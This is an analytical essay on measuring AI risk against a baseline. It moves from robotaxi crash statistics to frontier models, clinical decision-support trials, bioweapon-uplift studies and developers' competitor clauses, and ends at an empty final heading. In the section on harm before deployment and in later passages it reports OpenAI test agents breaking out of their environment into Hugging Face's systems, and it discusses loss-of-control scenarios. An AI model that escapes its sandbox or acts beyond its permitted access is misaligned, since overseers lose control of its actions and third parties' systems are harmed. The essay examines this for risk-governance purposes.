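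Neither result transfers directly to robotaxis. At their current crash rate, Waymo's cars would have had about a fifth as many injury crashes as average human drivers over the extra miles that ride-hailing added, so an increase like the one Barrios and colleagues found is less likely. But robotaxis can't repeat all of Uber's benefit, because where drunk people already take Uber instead of driving, a robotaxi mostly replaces a sober Uber driver.

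### Kalra and Groves on waiting for better cars

The comparison so far leaves out any improvement in the cars' safety after launch. One argument for launching early, when the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers, is that they get better with driving. In *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing automated cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

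*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the 2017 documentation by Kalra and Groves, describes a model that calculates road deaths each year with and without self-driving cars. The user has to supply the assumptions, including how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade old ones, how much extra travel they cause, and how safe ordinary cars become.

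RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures that they examined.

| | Early launch | Delayed launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Already reached |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
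| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early launch saved more lives than waiting in the long term in all 500 futures. It also saved more in the short term in "nearly all conditions", according to a passage of the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017). In some futures, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

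Very little of this gain comes from the first cars being 10 per cent safer. An early launch helps mainly by bringing forward the years when self-driving cars are much safer and drive far more miles. About 37,000 Americans died on the roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that were 10 per cent safer and drove 5 per cent of all miles would save about 185 lives a year, while cars that were 90 per cent safer and drove half of all miles would save about 16,650.

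The argument therefore depends on two assumptions. The first is that cars need wide use on public roads to improve quickly. *The Enemy of Good* says that waiting might cause few extra deaths if the cars could improve rapidly without wide use, but calls this implausible. Waymo's record suggests that it was less implausible than the report suggests. After years of tests with safety drivers, its cars reached almost their current advantage in injury crashes within their first few million driverless miles, before they were common anywhere. This evidence covers one company and injuries, not deaths, and moving into harder areas may have hidden some later improvement.

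The second assumption is that people take decades to switch to self-driving cars, so a late start delays all later adoption. This assumption has held up better. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's driverless cars have covered less than a ten-thousandth of that in total.

A threshold of 10 per cent also has practical problems. If the cars led to 11 per cent more driving, the benefit would disappear. And nobody could confirm such a small reduction in deaths before a large launch. A fleet would need to drive about 35 billion miles to show a 10 per cent reduction, by the same method that gave 9 billion miles for a 20 per cent one. That is only about 1 per cent of a year's American driving, but about 130 times what Waymo has driven. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

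Kalra and Groves say that launching at 10 per cent may be too permissive given what people expect of machines, and that a "middle ground" may save the most lives. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and says that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

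### Koopman and Widen's objections

In 2017 a German government ethics commission said the state should license automated cars only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. This requirement is called a positive risk balance. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) agree that this requirement is necessary but argue that it is not enough.

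Koopman and Widen first object to putting today's road users at greater risk for the sake of tomorrow's. The people who die don't benefit from the much safer technology that developers might use to justify extra deaths now, and that technology may never arrive. This is a good objection to launching cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. It has less force against Kalra and Groves, whose proposal is for cars that are safer than average from the first day, but it does apply if the estimate of 10 per cent is wrong or if the cars add enough traffic to cancel the gain. Koopman and Widen also make the proposal sound less cautious than it was by presenting it as a case for launching after any measurable improvement and leaving out the middle ground.

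**Risk transfer.** A lower death total can include new victims, as with passenger-side airbags. Koopman and Widen quote an example from Noah Goodall in which an automated car kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives on net but makes pedestrians less safe in order to protect people in cars. They also imagine cars that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses, an outcome few people would accept.

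Regulators can check whether harm has shifted from one group to another by counting crashes separately for each group. Waymo's peer-reviewed study found no significant increase in any of its crash types, but those types don't separate out some vulnerable groups, such as road workers and disabled people. A small group may also have too few crashes for the data to show a real increase. Better data could reveal a shift in harm, but wouldn't determine how many saved passengers would justify one additional pedestrian death.

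**Gains from other equipment.** New automated cars often have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Koopman and Widen point out that this braking could produce the entire safety gain while the driving software makes the car less safe. They call this a risk subsidy.

Suppose the average car has 100 crashes over some distance, and a new car with automatic brakes has 80. Switching on the new car's automated driver raises this to 90. The manufacturer can truthfully say that its car is 10 per cent safer than the average one, but its customers would be safer still if they drove it themselves. Something like this may already have happened with one automation feature. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall, which estimated that early users' crash rate was 11 per cent higher with the feature on than off, although still well below the national average. That feature needed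 a human to supervise it, so the result is weak evidence about driverless taxis.

Comparing the automated driver with human drivers in similarly equipped cars corrects for this. In the insurance study, Waymo still had an advantage over recent-model cars driven by humans, so the objection is more serious for a company that compares a new car only with the national average.

The robotaxis in a fleet all run the same software, so a bad update could cause many crashes before the company withdrew it, whereas human drivers make mistakes separately. Koopman and Widen also worry that events outside the cars, such as a power cut that turns off traffic lights or an overloaded phone network, could disrupt hundreds of cars at once.

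This is the hardest of their objections to answer with crash data. A fleet might normally save 100 lives a year but have a 5 per cent chance each year of a fault that kills 2,000 people. The fault would cost an average of 100 lives a year, so the fleet would save no lives on balance. Yet there is about a 60 per cent chance that ten years would pass without the fault, and the records would show 100 lives saved in each of those years. The usual error bars would not reflect this risk, because they assume that crashes happen independently.

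These numbers are invented, and a real company can reduce the danger by trying an update on a few cars first, keeping the old version ready, and testing how the cars behave in a power cut. The number of cars on the road also limits how many people a fault could hurt. But that limit rises as the fleet grows, so a clean record from a few thousand taxis is weaker evidence about a fleet of a few million.

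### What cities and regulators can measure and correct

Empty miles are the easiest problem to deal with. California already collects the figures, and other places could require the same reports. A city that wanted less empty driving could charge companies for it.

Displaced travel is harder to measure because nobody can observe the trip a passenger would otherwise have taken. Researchers can ask passengers, but they may not know what they would have done, and their answers could change as prices fall. With detailed ridership data like the data Uber supplied, researchers could check directly whether deaths fall where robotaxi use grows, and whether the drop comes at night, when there are more drunk drivers to replace. If robotaxis drew people mainly from buses and trains, a city could raise the cost of robotaxi trips or improve public transport.

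Risk transfers and gains from other equipment also show up in data if companies report who was hurt and researchers choose a comparable car. Engineers can look for fleet-wide faults and limit how far they spread, but anyone estimating the chance of a fault that has never happened has to rely on judgement about the software and how the company tests it, because the crash record contains no examples.

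## What do frontier models replace?

A frontier model could replace human work on a task, an existing tool such as a search engine, another company's model, or a future without advanced AI. Human work is the closest match to the human driver a self-driving car replaces, but comparing a model with human work covers only ordinary mistakes, not catastrophes.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), developers already use several of these baselines, comparing a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to the chosen baseline. European transport regulation has a similar rule, known by the French acronym GAMAB, that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Unlike a new railway signalling system, which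 usually has an obvious predecessor, a frontier model has several possible ones.

The table applies the four conditions for a trustworthy subtraction to each candidate.

| Baseline | Does the old activity stop? | Are the harms of the same kind? | Can anyone measure both rates? | Is the model free of larger harms of another kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human work on a task | Sometimes, for that task | Yes, for ordinary errors | Often, at some expense | No |
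| Existing tools such as search engines | Rarely | Mostly, for misuse by people | Partly, through experiments | Not if the model can act by itself |
| Another company's model | Only if users switch | Yes | Partly, through shared tests | Only if the new model is no more capable |
| A future without advanced AI | No, because it is a hazard and not an activity | Only for a shared outcome such as extinction | No | No |

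People who start using a chatbot still use search engines, and a company that releases a model doesn't make its rivals withdraw theirs.

### AI compared with professionals

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. In early 2025 it gave half its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check their notes during a visit. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice. A red warning interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can then ignore it.

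*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits in 15 clinics. Penda had assigned the tool at random within each clinic, and the study included 57 clinicians who had it and 49 who didn't. A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing that the study involved an AI tool.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Reduction (95% interval) |
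|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | about 28% | about 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Ordering tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 50% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The shares in the middle columns follow from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the subtraction used for cars also works for diagnosis.

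Net change = (0.290 × 400,000) − (0.345 × 400,000) = 116,000 − 138,000 = −22,000 visits with a diagnostic error

When a clinician uses a frontier model during a visit, the assisted visit replaces an unassisted one. The same kinds of errors occur in both, and they have been counted in both, so for this narrow purpose the comparison is about as good as Waymo's.

The study has weaknesses too. The doctors graded notes without seeing patients, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could look better than it is. The doctors also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors. OpenAI funded the study, selected the panel and supplied several co-authors. Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About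 60 per cent of patients gave no answer.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that measured harm to patients more directly, by following 9,691 patients of 103 Penda clinicians for 14 days. Independent experts again rated the assisted clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 patients whose clinicians did not (2.0 per cent).

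The odds of treatment failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients and 401 of the others. The 95 per cent interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial can't show whether the tool prevented any treatment failures. A co-author told WEMU (*This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, roughly 14 times as many as this one had.

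Waymo's record has the same gap for deaths, although the severe events here are only failed treatments in primary care.

The tool also made mistakes. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Missy Cummings, who raised the question of Waymo's remote helpers, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that automating driving likewise moves human error from the road to the code, where it can stay hidden until a particular situation triggers it.

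Even the human baseline can change. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among assisted visits but stayed at 45 to 50 per cent among unassisted ones. Clinicians seem to have learned from the warnings. If Penda later switched the tool off and measured the same clinicians again, they might make fewer errors than they did before they used it, and the tool's benefit would then look smaller.

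### Comparing an AI system with people when nobody knows the right answer

In the Penda study, a panel of doctors judged what counted as an error. Many organisations have no such check, because the right answer can't be known, emerges only years later or costs too much to establish, or because nobody wants to collect it. A bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

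Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a method for these cases. They work at Data61, part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Their starting point is the familiar subtraction, but they treat risk as a list of separate quantities, including safety, fairness, privacy and cost. Since nobody can measure most of them directly, the method compares the two systems on things that people can observe:

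- **Predictability** is how far a system's answers change when someone repeats a question or rewords it.
- **Capability** covers benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost.
- **Interaction dominance** is how the systems do against each other in games with automatic scoring, such as trying to change the opponent's mind.

Under this method, one system is better overall only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise the two are incomparable, and the next step is to look for a further test that could show which is better.

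Chen and colleagues tried part of the method on an organisation that assesses written applications. Two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The organisation wanted to replace one of the first two scorers with a language model.

The researchers had the model assess each application ten times and then gave it reworded and reordered versions. Its scores were stable, though slightly more sensitive to rewording than people's were. It agreed with human reviewers less often than they agreed with each other, and it changed how often the third reviewer stepped in. Its scores may also have favoured large suppliers. Using the model saved time but gave applicants a new way to cheat, by hiding instructions to it in their documents. The paper reports these findings without figures,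 so it illustrates the method more than it tests it. Under the method's rule, neither arrangement would count as better, because the AI reviewer was faster but less secure.

A reviewer can be consistent without being accurate. One who gave every application a 3 would get a perfect score for consistency. Agreement with people doesn't establish accuracy either, because a model that disagrees with them may be making mistakes or catching theirs. The method is useful for showing an organisation that something has changed and where to look, but it can't show which system is right.

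Two of its assumptions matter more for frontier models: that the existing human process is tolerably safe, and that the AI "does not introduce qualitatively new risks that overwhelm existing safeguards" (the fourth condition in the table). An organisation using a model to score applications can reasonably make the second assumption and watch for trouble. But an assessment of catastrophic risk can't assume this, because whether frontier models introduce such risks is the question in dispute.

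### Why fewer errors don't add up to a lower risk of catastrophe

Clinicians miss diagnoses and programmers write bugs. Those errors kill people and cost money, so a model that reduces them does good. But the harms people fear from frontier models include help with making a pathogen, automated attacks on computer networks, and systems that act against their developers' wishes. An ordinary clinic visit never carried such risks. The separate rows below show the subtraction for a model that assists clinicians.

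| Harm | With the model | Without the model | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error, per year at Penda | 116,000 | 138,000 | −22,000 |
| Chance that this model contributes to a catastrophe | unknown | 0 | unknown, but not negative |

Eliminating every diagnostic error would change only the first row. Adding rows for lawyers, teachers and programmers would increase the total benefit but would not fill the empty cell in the second row. Someone could still decide that the benefits outweigh the danger, but they would first have to estimate the danger separately.

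Some human work carries a small chance of catastrophe. A laboratory worker who handles dangerous viruses could let one escape, and if a model prevented such accidents, the risk it removed could be subtracted from the risk it adds. That is a claim about preventing other catastrophes, and it needs evidence from laboratories. The subtraction is harder to justify for human hackers, because they don't stop working when a model learns to hack, and many of them will use it.

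Calculating risk one customer at a time can also leave out the second row, the risk from the model's existence. AI Consult works with any suitable model, and Penda chose GPT-4o from those on the market. GPT-4o would still have existed if Penda had cancelled the tool, so the clinics could fairly leave the model's wider dangers out of their calculation. Every other customer can do the same, so none of them counts those dangers, even though the developer built the model because it expected all of them to pay for it. Somebody has to make the comparison for the model as a whole, and at that level there is no single old activity whose risk can be subtracted.

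### Harm before deployment

Self-driving cars, including test cars, do their harm while driving, and a regulator can count the miles they drive. A frontier model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, before it has taken over anyone's work.

In July 2026, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Independent investigators estimated that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). The agents weren't doing a job that a person would otherwise have done, so there was no risk from replaced human work to subtract from the risk they added.

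This also makes the usual kind of rate a poor measure for AI models. Crashes per million miles works for cars because harm rises roughly with miles driven. Harm per million conversations would leave out incidents during testing, and a developer could make the rate look better by selling more conversations. A model that was never released would have no rate, even though it might have broken into another company's computers.

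### Does the danger lie in the uses or in the capability?

The argument so far treats a frontier model as having a single total risk. Many people who study technology would object that electricity, for example, has no single total risk. They would say that wiring, heaters and electric chairs each have their own risks, and that an analyst should compare each with whatever it replaced.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known version of this argument about AI. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of their essay (2025), they regard AI as a "normal" technology akin to electricity and reject treating it like a separate species. A later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, restates the core of the thesis: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." A more capable model affects society only through a long chain of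 events, which Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide into methods, products, early adoption and wider adaptation. People can intervene at each stage, and many limits on what a system can do are external, so it can't remove them by improving itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't dismiss catastrophic risk, and they expect AI to have profound effects. They want societies to build resilience, the ability to absorb and respond to harm that nobody predicted. If they are right, it makes sense to compare each use of a model with its own baseline. A general-purpose model, like steel, has so many uses that a single figure for its net risk may not mean much.

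The Penda study gives them some support. In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4 per cent, which was indistinguishable from no effect. Penda then fixed delays in the software, coached its staff and showed clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved. In the following weeks, the reduction was 13 per cent. The two intervals overlap, so part of the difference may be chance, but other results also suggest an improvement. At first, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved about as often as clinicians without it would have. By the end, they did so in 20 per cent of visits, compared with 40 per cent for the group without the tool. The underlying model, GPT-4o, was the same throughout, so its benchmark score could not have predicted this change.

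Those who treat general capability as the hazard reply that nobody can list all the uses. People use the same frontier model in different industries, combine it with other software, and find uses that its developer never intended. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways their systems could be misused. If the worst use is missing from the list, adding up the others won't reveal it. But a developer can test a model's capabilities before release.

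The more careful statements of this view also consider context. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a model's capabilities a key risk factor, but says risk also depends on how many malicious people there are, what they can do and how well society has prepared. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) would call a capability dangerous only if access to it significantly raised the risk of harm over a baseline of what people could do without the model.

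Testing capabilities doesn't produce the number that the subtraction needs, either. American aviation rules call for a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards. These thresholds may work well as warnings, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that they mainly show that a harm is possible and often neglect outside factors that affect how likely it is.

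Regulators can combine the two approaches. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends technology-specific rules only when technology-neutral rules are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and technology-specific rules would do more good than harm. According to the paper, general-purpose AI, like nuclear technology, carries a risk of catastrophe that single-task AI does not.

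The Hugging Face break-in challenges the claim that risk arises only at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that connecting agents to tools and a network is a kind of deployment, and that the remedy is better isolation, an external limit of the sort they favour. That answer is reasonable, but it means internal tests belong on the list of uses, and these tests replace no older activity. The incident also counts against their view that keeping AI systems under control doesn't "even seem particularly hard", since a leading developer failed to do it.

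One incident can't settle the general question. A better test would vary the safeguards and the model separately, holding the other fixed each time. The results would favour Narayanan and Kapoor if serious incidents depended mostly on the safeguards, and more capable models caused no more trouble behind the same ones. They would favour the other side if incidents rose with capability in unrelated settings, or if safeguards that had contained one model regularly failed with the next. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to track when AI agents cross capability thresholds, and say that such crossings would put more stress on their claims about barriers outside the technology.

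Even if the use-by-use view were clearly right, not every use of a frontier model would replace something comparable to a human driver. For a clinic, the baseline is a visit without the tool. For someone who wants to make a biological weapon, the baseline is what that person could have done with a search engine, a textbook or a rival company's model.

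## Can existing tools and rival models serve as the baseline for a new model?

Existing tools and rival models can serve as a baseline for misuse, but the comparison estimates only how much one release adds to the danger. It doesn't show whether the total danger is acceptable. If every developer compares its new model with the latest ones on the market, the total can keep rising while each increase looks small. Even so, several leading developers have put such comparisons into their safety policies.

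### How marginal risk entered the debate

The idea of marginal risk became prominent in the debate over open models, which anyone can download and modify. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that research on the dangers of these models often didn't compare them with existing tools. If a model explains how to grow a bacterium and a library book explains it equally well, the model's answer may be alarming but adds little risk. They proposed assessing what attackers can already do and how well existing defences work before assessing what an open model changes.

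In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply the same test to the most capable open models. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. Tse and colleagues say that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere, but that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. They also want developers to test what a skilled attacker could get from a model after removing its safeguards, since anyone who downloads the model can try to remove them.

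A percentage alone is a poor way to report marginal risk, because an analyst also needs an estimate of the baseline to say how bad an increase is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### A trial against internet search

Hong and colleagues (2026) measured an existing-tools baseline directly. They gave 153 novices a biology laboratory task; 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core task, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent).

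Net change = 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points

With so few successes, the trial provides little evidence about modest effects. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher. The AI group's true success rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of the other group's to nearly three times as high. The trial is good evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out that they doubled the small share who succeed. A doubling would matter for catastrophic misuse, since one success could be enough. A trial would need about 640 people, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

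The models in the trial dated from mid-2025. Laboratory trials take months to run and publish, while developers release new models several times a year, so people will usually have stopped using the tested models by the time the results are published. The result is evidence about what those models added to internet search, and a more capable successor could add more.

The trial also tested only novices, so it can't show whether a model has crossed a separate threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risk. That threshold covers models that could help a well-resourced team develop a new chemical or biological weapon by standing in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

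For cyberattacks, analysts can start from records of past incidents. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides attacks into scenarios, such as a criminal group breaking into a small business through its public-facing software and demanding a ransom. The analysts estimate each part of the scenario assuming that AI gives the attackers no significant help, then again assuming that all the attackers use AI fully. The marginal risk is the difference between the two estimates.

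A baseline without AI is getting harder to observe. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. Records from 2025 onwards therefore include attacks that AI made easier. An analyst who wants that baseline has to use older records, made when both software and defences were different.

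Some risks have no such baseline. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), notes that the method applies differently to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because there is no "baseline" to subtract. For example, search engines can help criminals, but they have never broken out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### With or without modern AI

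A developer comparing its model with existing technology must decide whether to count other AI models as part of that technology. Alaga and Chen call the two options pre-AI and post-AI baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

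The choice of baseline matters more with every release. Suppose each new model completely replaces the previous one and carries 10 per cent more risk.

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Risk relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 1.10 |
| 3rd | 10% | 1.33 |
| 5th | 10% | 1.61 |
| 10th | 10% | 2.59 |
| 20th | 10% | 6.73 |

By the tenth release the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start, although no single release raised it by more than 10 per cent. A rule that allowed up to 50 per cent more risk than the starting model would have stopped the fifth release, while one that allowed up to 15 per cent more than the previous model would not have stopped any of them. Requiring smaller steps doesn't help much, because a developer can release more often. Twenty releases that each add 5 per cent multiply the risk by about 2.7.

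*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk. It calls the practice a "slippery slope" for open models in particular. Open releases make the problem worse because they stay in the post-AI baseline permanently. As Tse and colleagues note, a company can open a closed model later but can't take an open one back.

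Real thresholds can have the same weakness. Jackson and colleagues quote one from the AI company Magic. A model reaches it by cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold. The quoted wording doesn't specify which tools to compare the model with. If the baseline were the best model already on sale, four successive models could each halve the cost without reaching the threshold, although together they would have cut it sixteenfold.

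Self-driving cars avoid this problem because their usual baseline is the human driver. If Waymo's injury crash rate rose by 10 per cent with each software update, and the company checked each update only against the previous one, its cars would become more dangerous than human drivers at the nineteenth update. Anyone comparing them with human drivers would see their advantage shrink from the first update.

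A company deciding today whether to release a model can't undo earlier releases, so a baseline fixed in 2023 overstates what its decision changes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* quotes Patwardhan and colleagues (2024), who suggested measuring what a particular release adds by comparing the new model with other available models (a post-AI baseline) instead of the web. Regulators and company boards also need to know how much danger the industry has created so far, which requires a pre-AI baseline. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

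### What the companies' policies allow

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six referred, openly or by implication, to the risk of their models relative to competitors'. The table gives the wording for five of the six at that date.

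| Company and date of policy | How other developers' models enter |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" its own |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security may change if a model is no more capable than public ones "that have weaker security" |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if a threat "would not occur without this particular model" |
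| Microsoft, February 2025 | The baseline includes "currently available open-weights models" |
| Amazon, February 2025 | The baseline is "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include models |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what its rival has done and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. The requirement for stronger safeguards prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it doesn't prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards each time that developer does, as long as they remain slightly stronger.

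Meta's test fails in a different way. If two companies each release a model that could enable the same attack, the attack would still occur if only one of the models were withheld, so neither is critical under the test. Williams and colleagues describe a legal parallel. A person works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would hold all five owners liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the death.

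Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting government. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, and that it justified the rewrite by saying the risk depends on what every frontier developer does.

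In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to the stricter measures on its own. The policy previously made an exception for bad behaviour by a rival, and that exception is now part of how the policy works.

The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months assessing the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry's total risk is high, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's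 board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Regular estimates of absolute risk would reveal a ratchet that comparisons with rivals would not show, but a high estimate doesn't oblige the company to stop.

Most developers have no fixed limit that would reveal such a drift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' policies. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

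### The European Code's "similarly safe or safer" models

Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code lets a signatory do less testing, and in particular skip independent outside evaluation, when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, and must have no known difference in design or safeguards likely to raise the risk.

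This resembles a competitor clause, but it limits which models can serve as the reference. The signatory must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A rival's recklessly released model would therefore not qualify. A rival's closed model would rarely qualify either, because the signatory seldom knows enough about it, so most comparisons will probably be with a company's own earlier models.

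The Code is more permissive about security, meaning protection against model theft. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing companies to compare their models with open ones when deciding how much security they need. This makes some sense, because thieves gain little from stealing a model that is no better than one they can download for free. They find it less clear whether the Code allows comparisons with competitors' models for other safeguards.

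### Whether the rival's users switch

A competitor clause assumes that the new risk replaces an old one. As with taxis and private cars, that is true only to the extent that people switch. Suppose a rival's poorly protected chatbot has 20 million users and causes 10 serious incidents per million users each year. Another company launches an equally risky chatbot and also attracts 20 million users.

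| Where the new chatbot's users come from | Incidents removed | Incidents added | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them leave the rival | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Half leave the rival and half are new to chatbots | 100 | 200 | +100 |
| None of them leave the rival | 0 | 200 | +200 |

The companies' clauses mostly concern safeguards, though, where the result is worse. Suppose a company already has 50 million users on a well-protected model that causes 2 incidents per million, then sees the rival's poor safeguards and weakens its own to match.

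Net change = (10 × 50) − (2 × 50) = +400 incidents a year

Nobody has switched. The rival is as dangerous as before, and 50 million more people now use an equally dangerous model. Williams and colleagues make this point about accidents such as bad health advice or help with a suicide attempt, which probably rise with the number of people exposed.

The argument for competitor clauses is stronger for deliberate misuse, because the risk then comes from the few people who want to do harm. If they would all use the rival's model anyway, another company's safeguards protect nobody. Williams and colleagues say this holds only if the attackers know that the rival's model can help them, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since one model may be strong where the other is weak.

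Even a partial failure of the first two conditions can matter. If 60 of 100 would-be attackers know about the rival's model and can run it, and the other 40 try only the famous chatbot, which refuses to help them, then weakening that chatbot's safeguards raises the number of attackers who get help from 60 to 100.

The ratchet figure of 2.6 also depends on switching, because it applies only if each model replaces the last. If the original model and all ten successors stayed in use, with equal numbers of users and risks that added up, the total risk would be about 18.5 times that of the original model.

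If a model acts against its developers' wishes, users' choices may not matter, because the danger can arise without any user. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control. A second such model could double the probability, and if both escaped, they might make each other more dangerous.

### Can one company's restraint make a difference?

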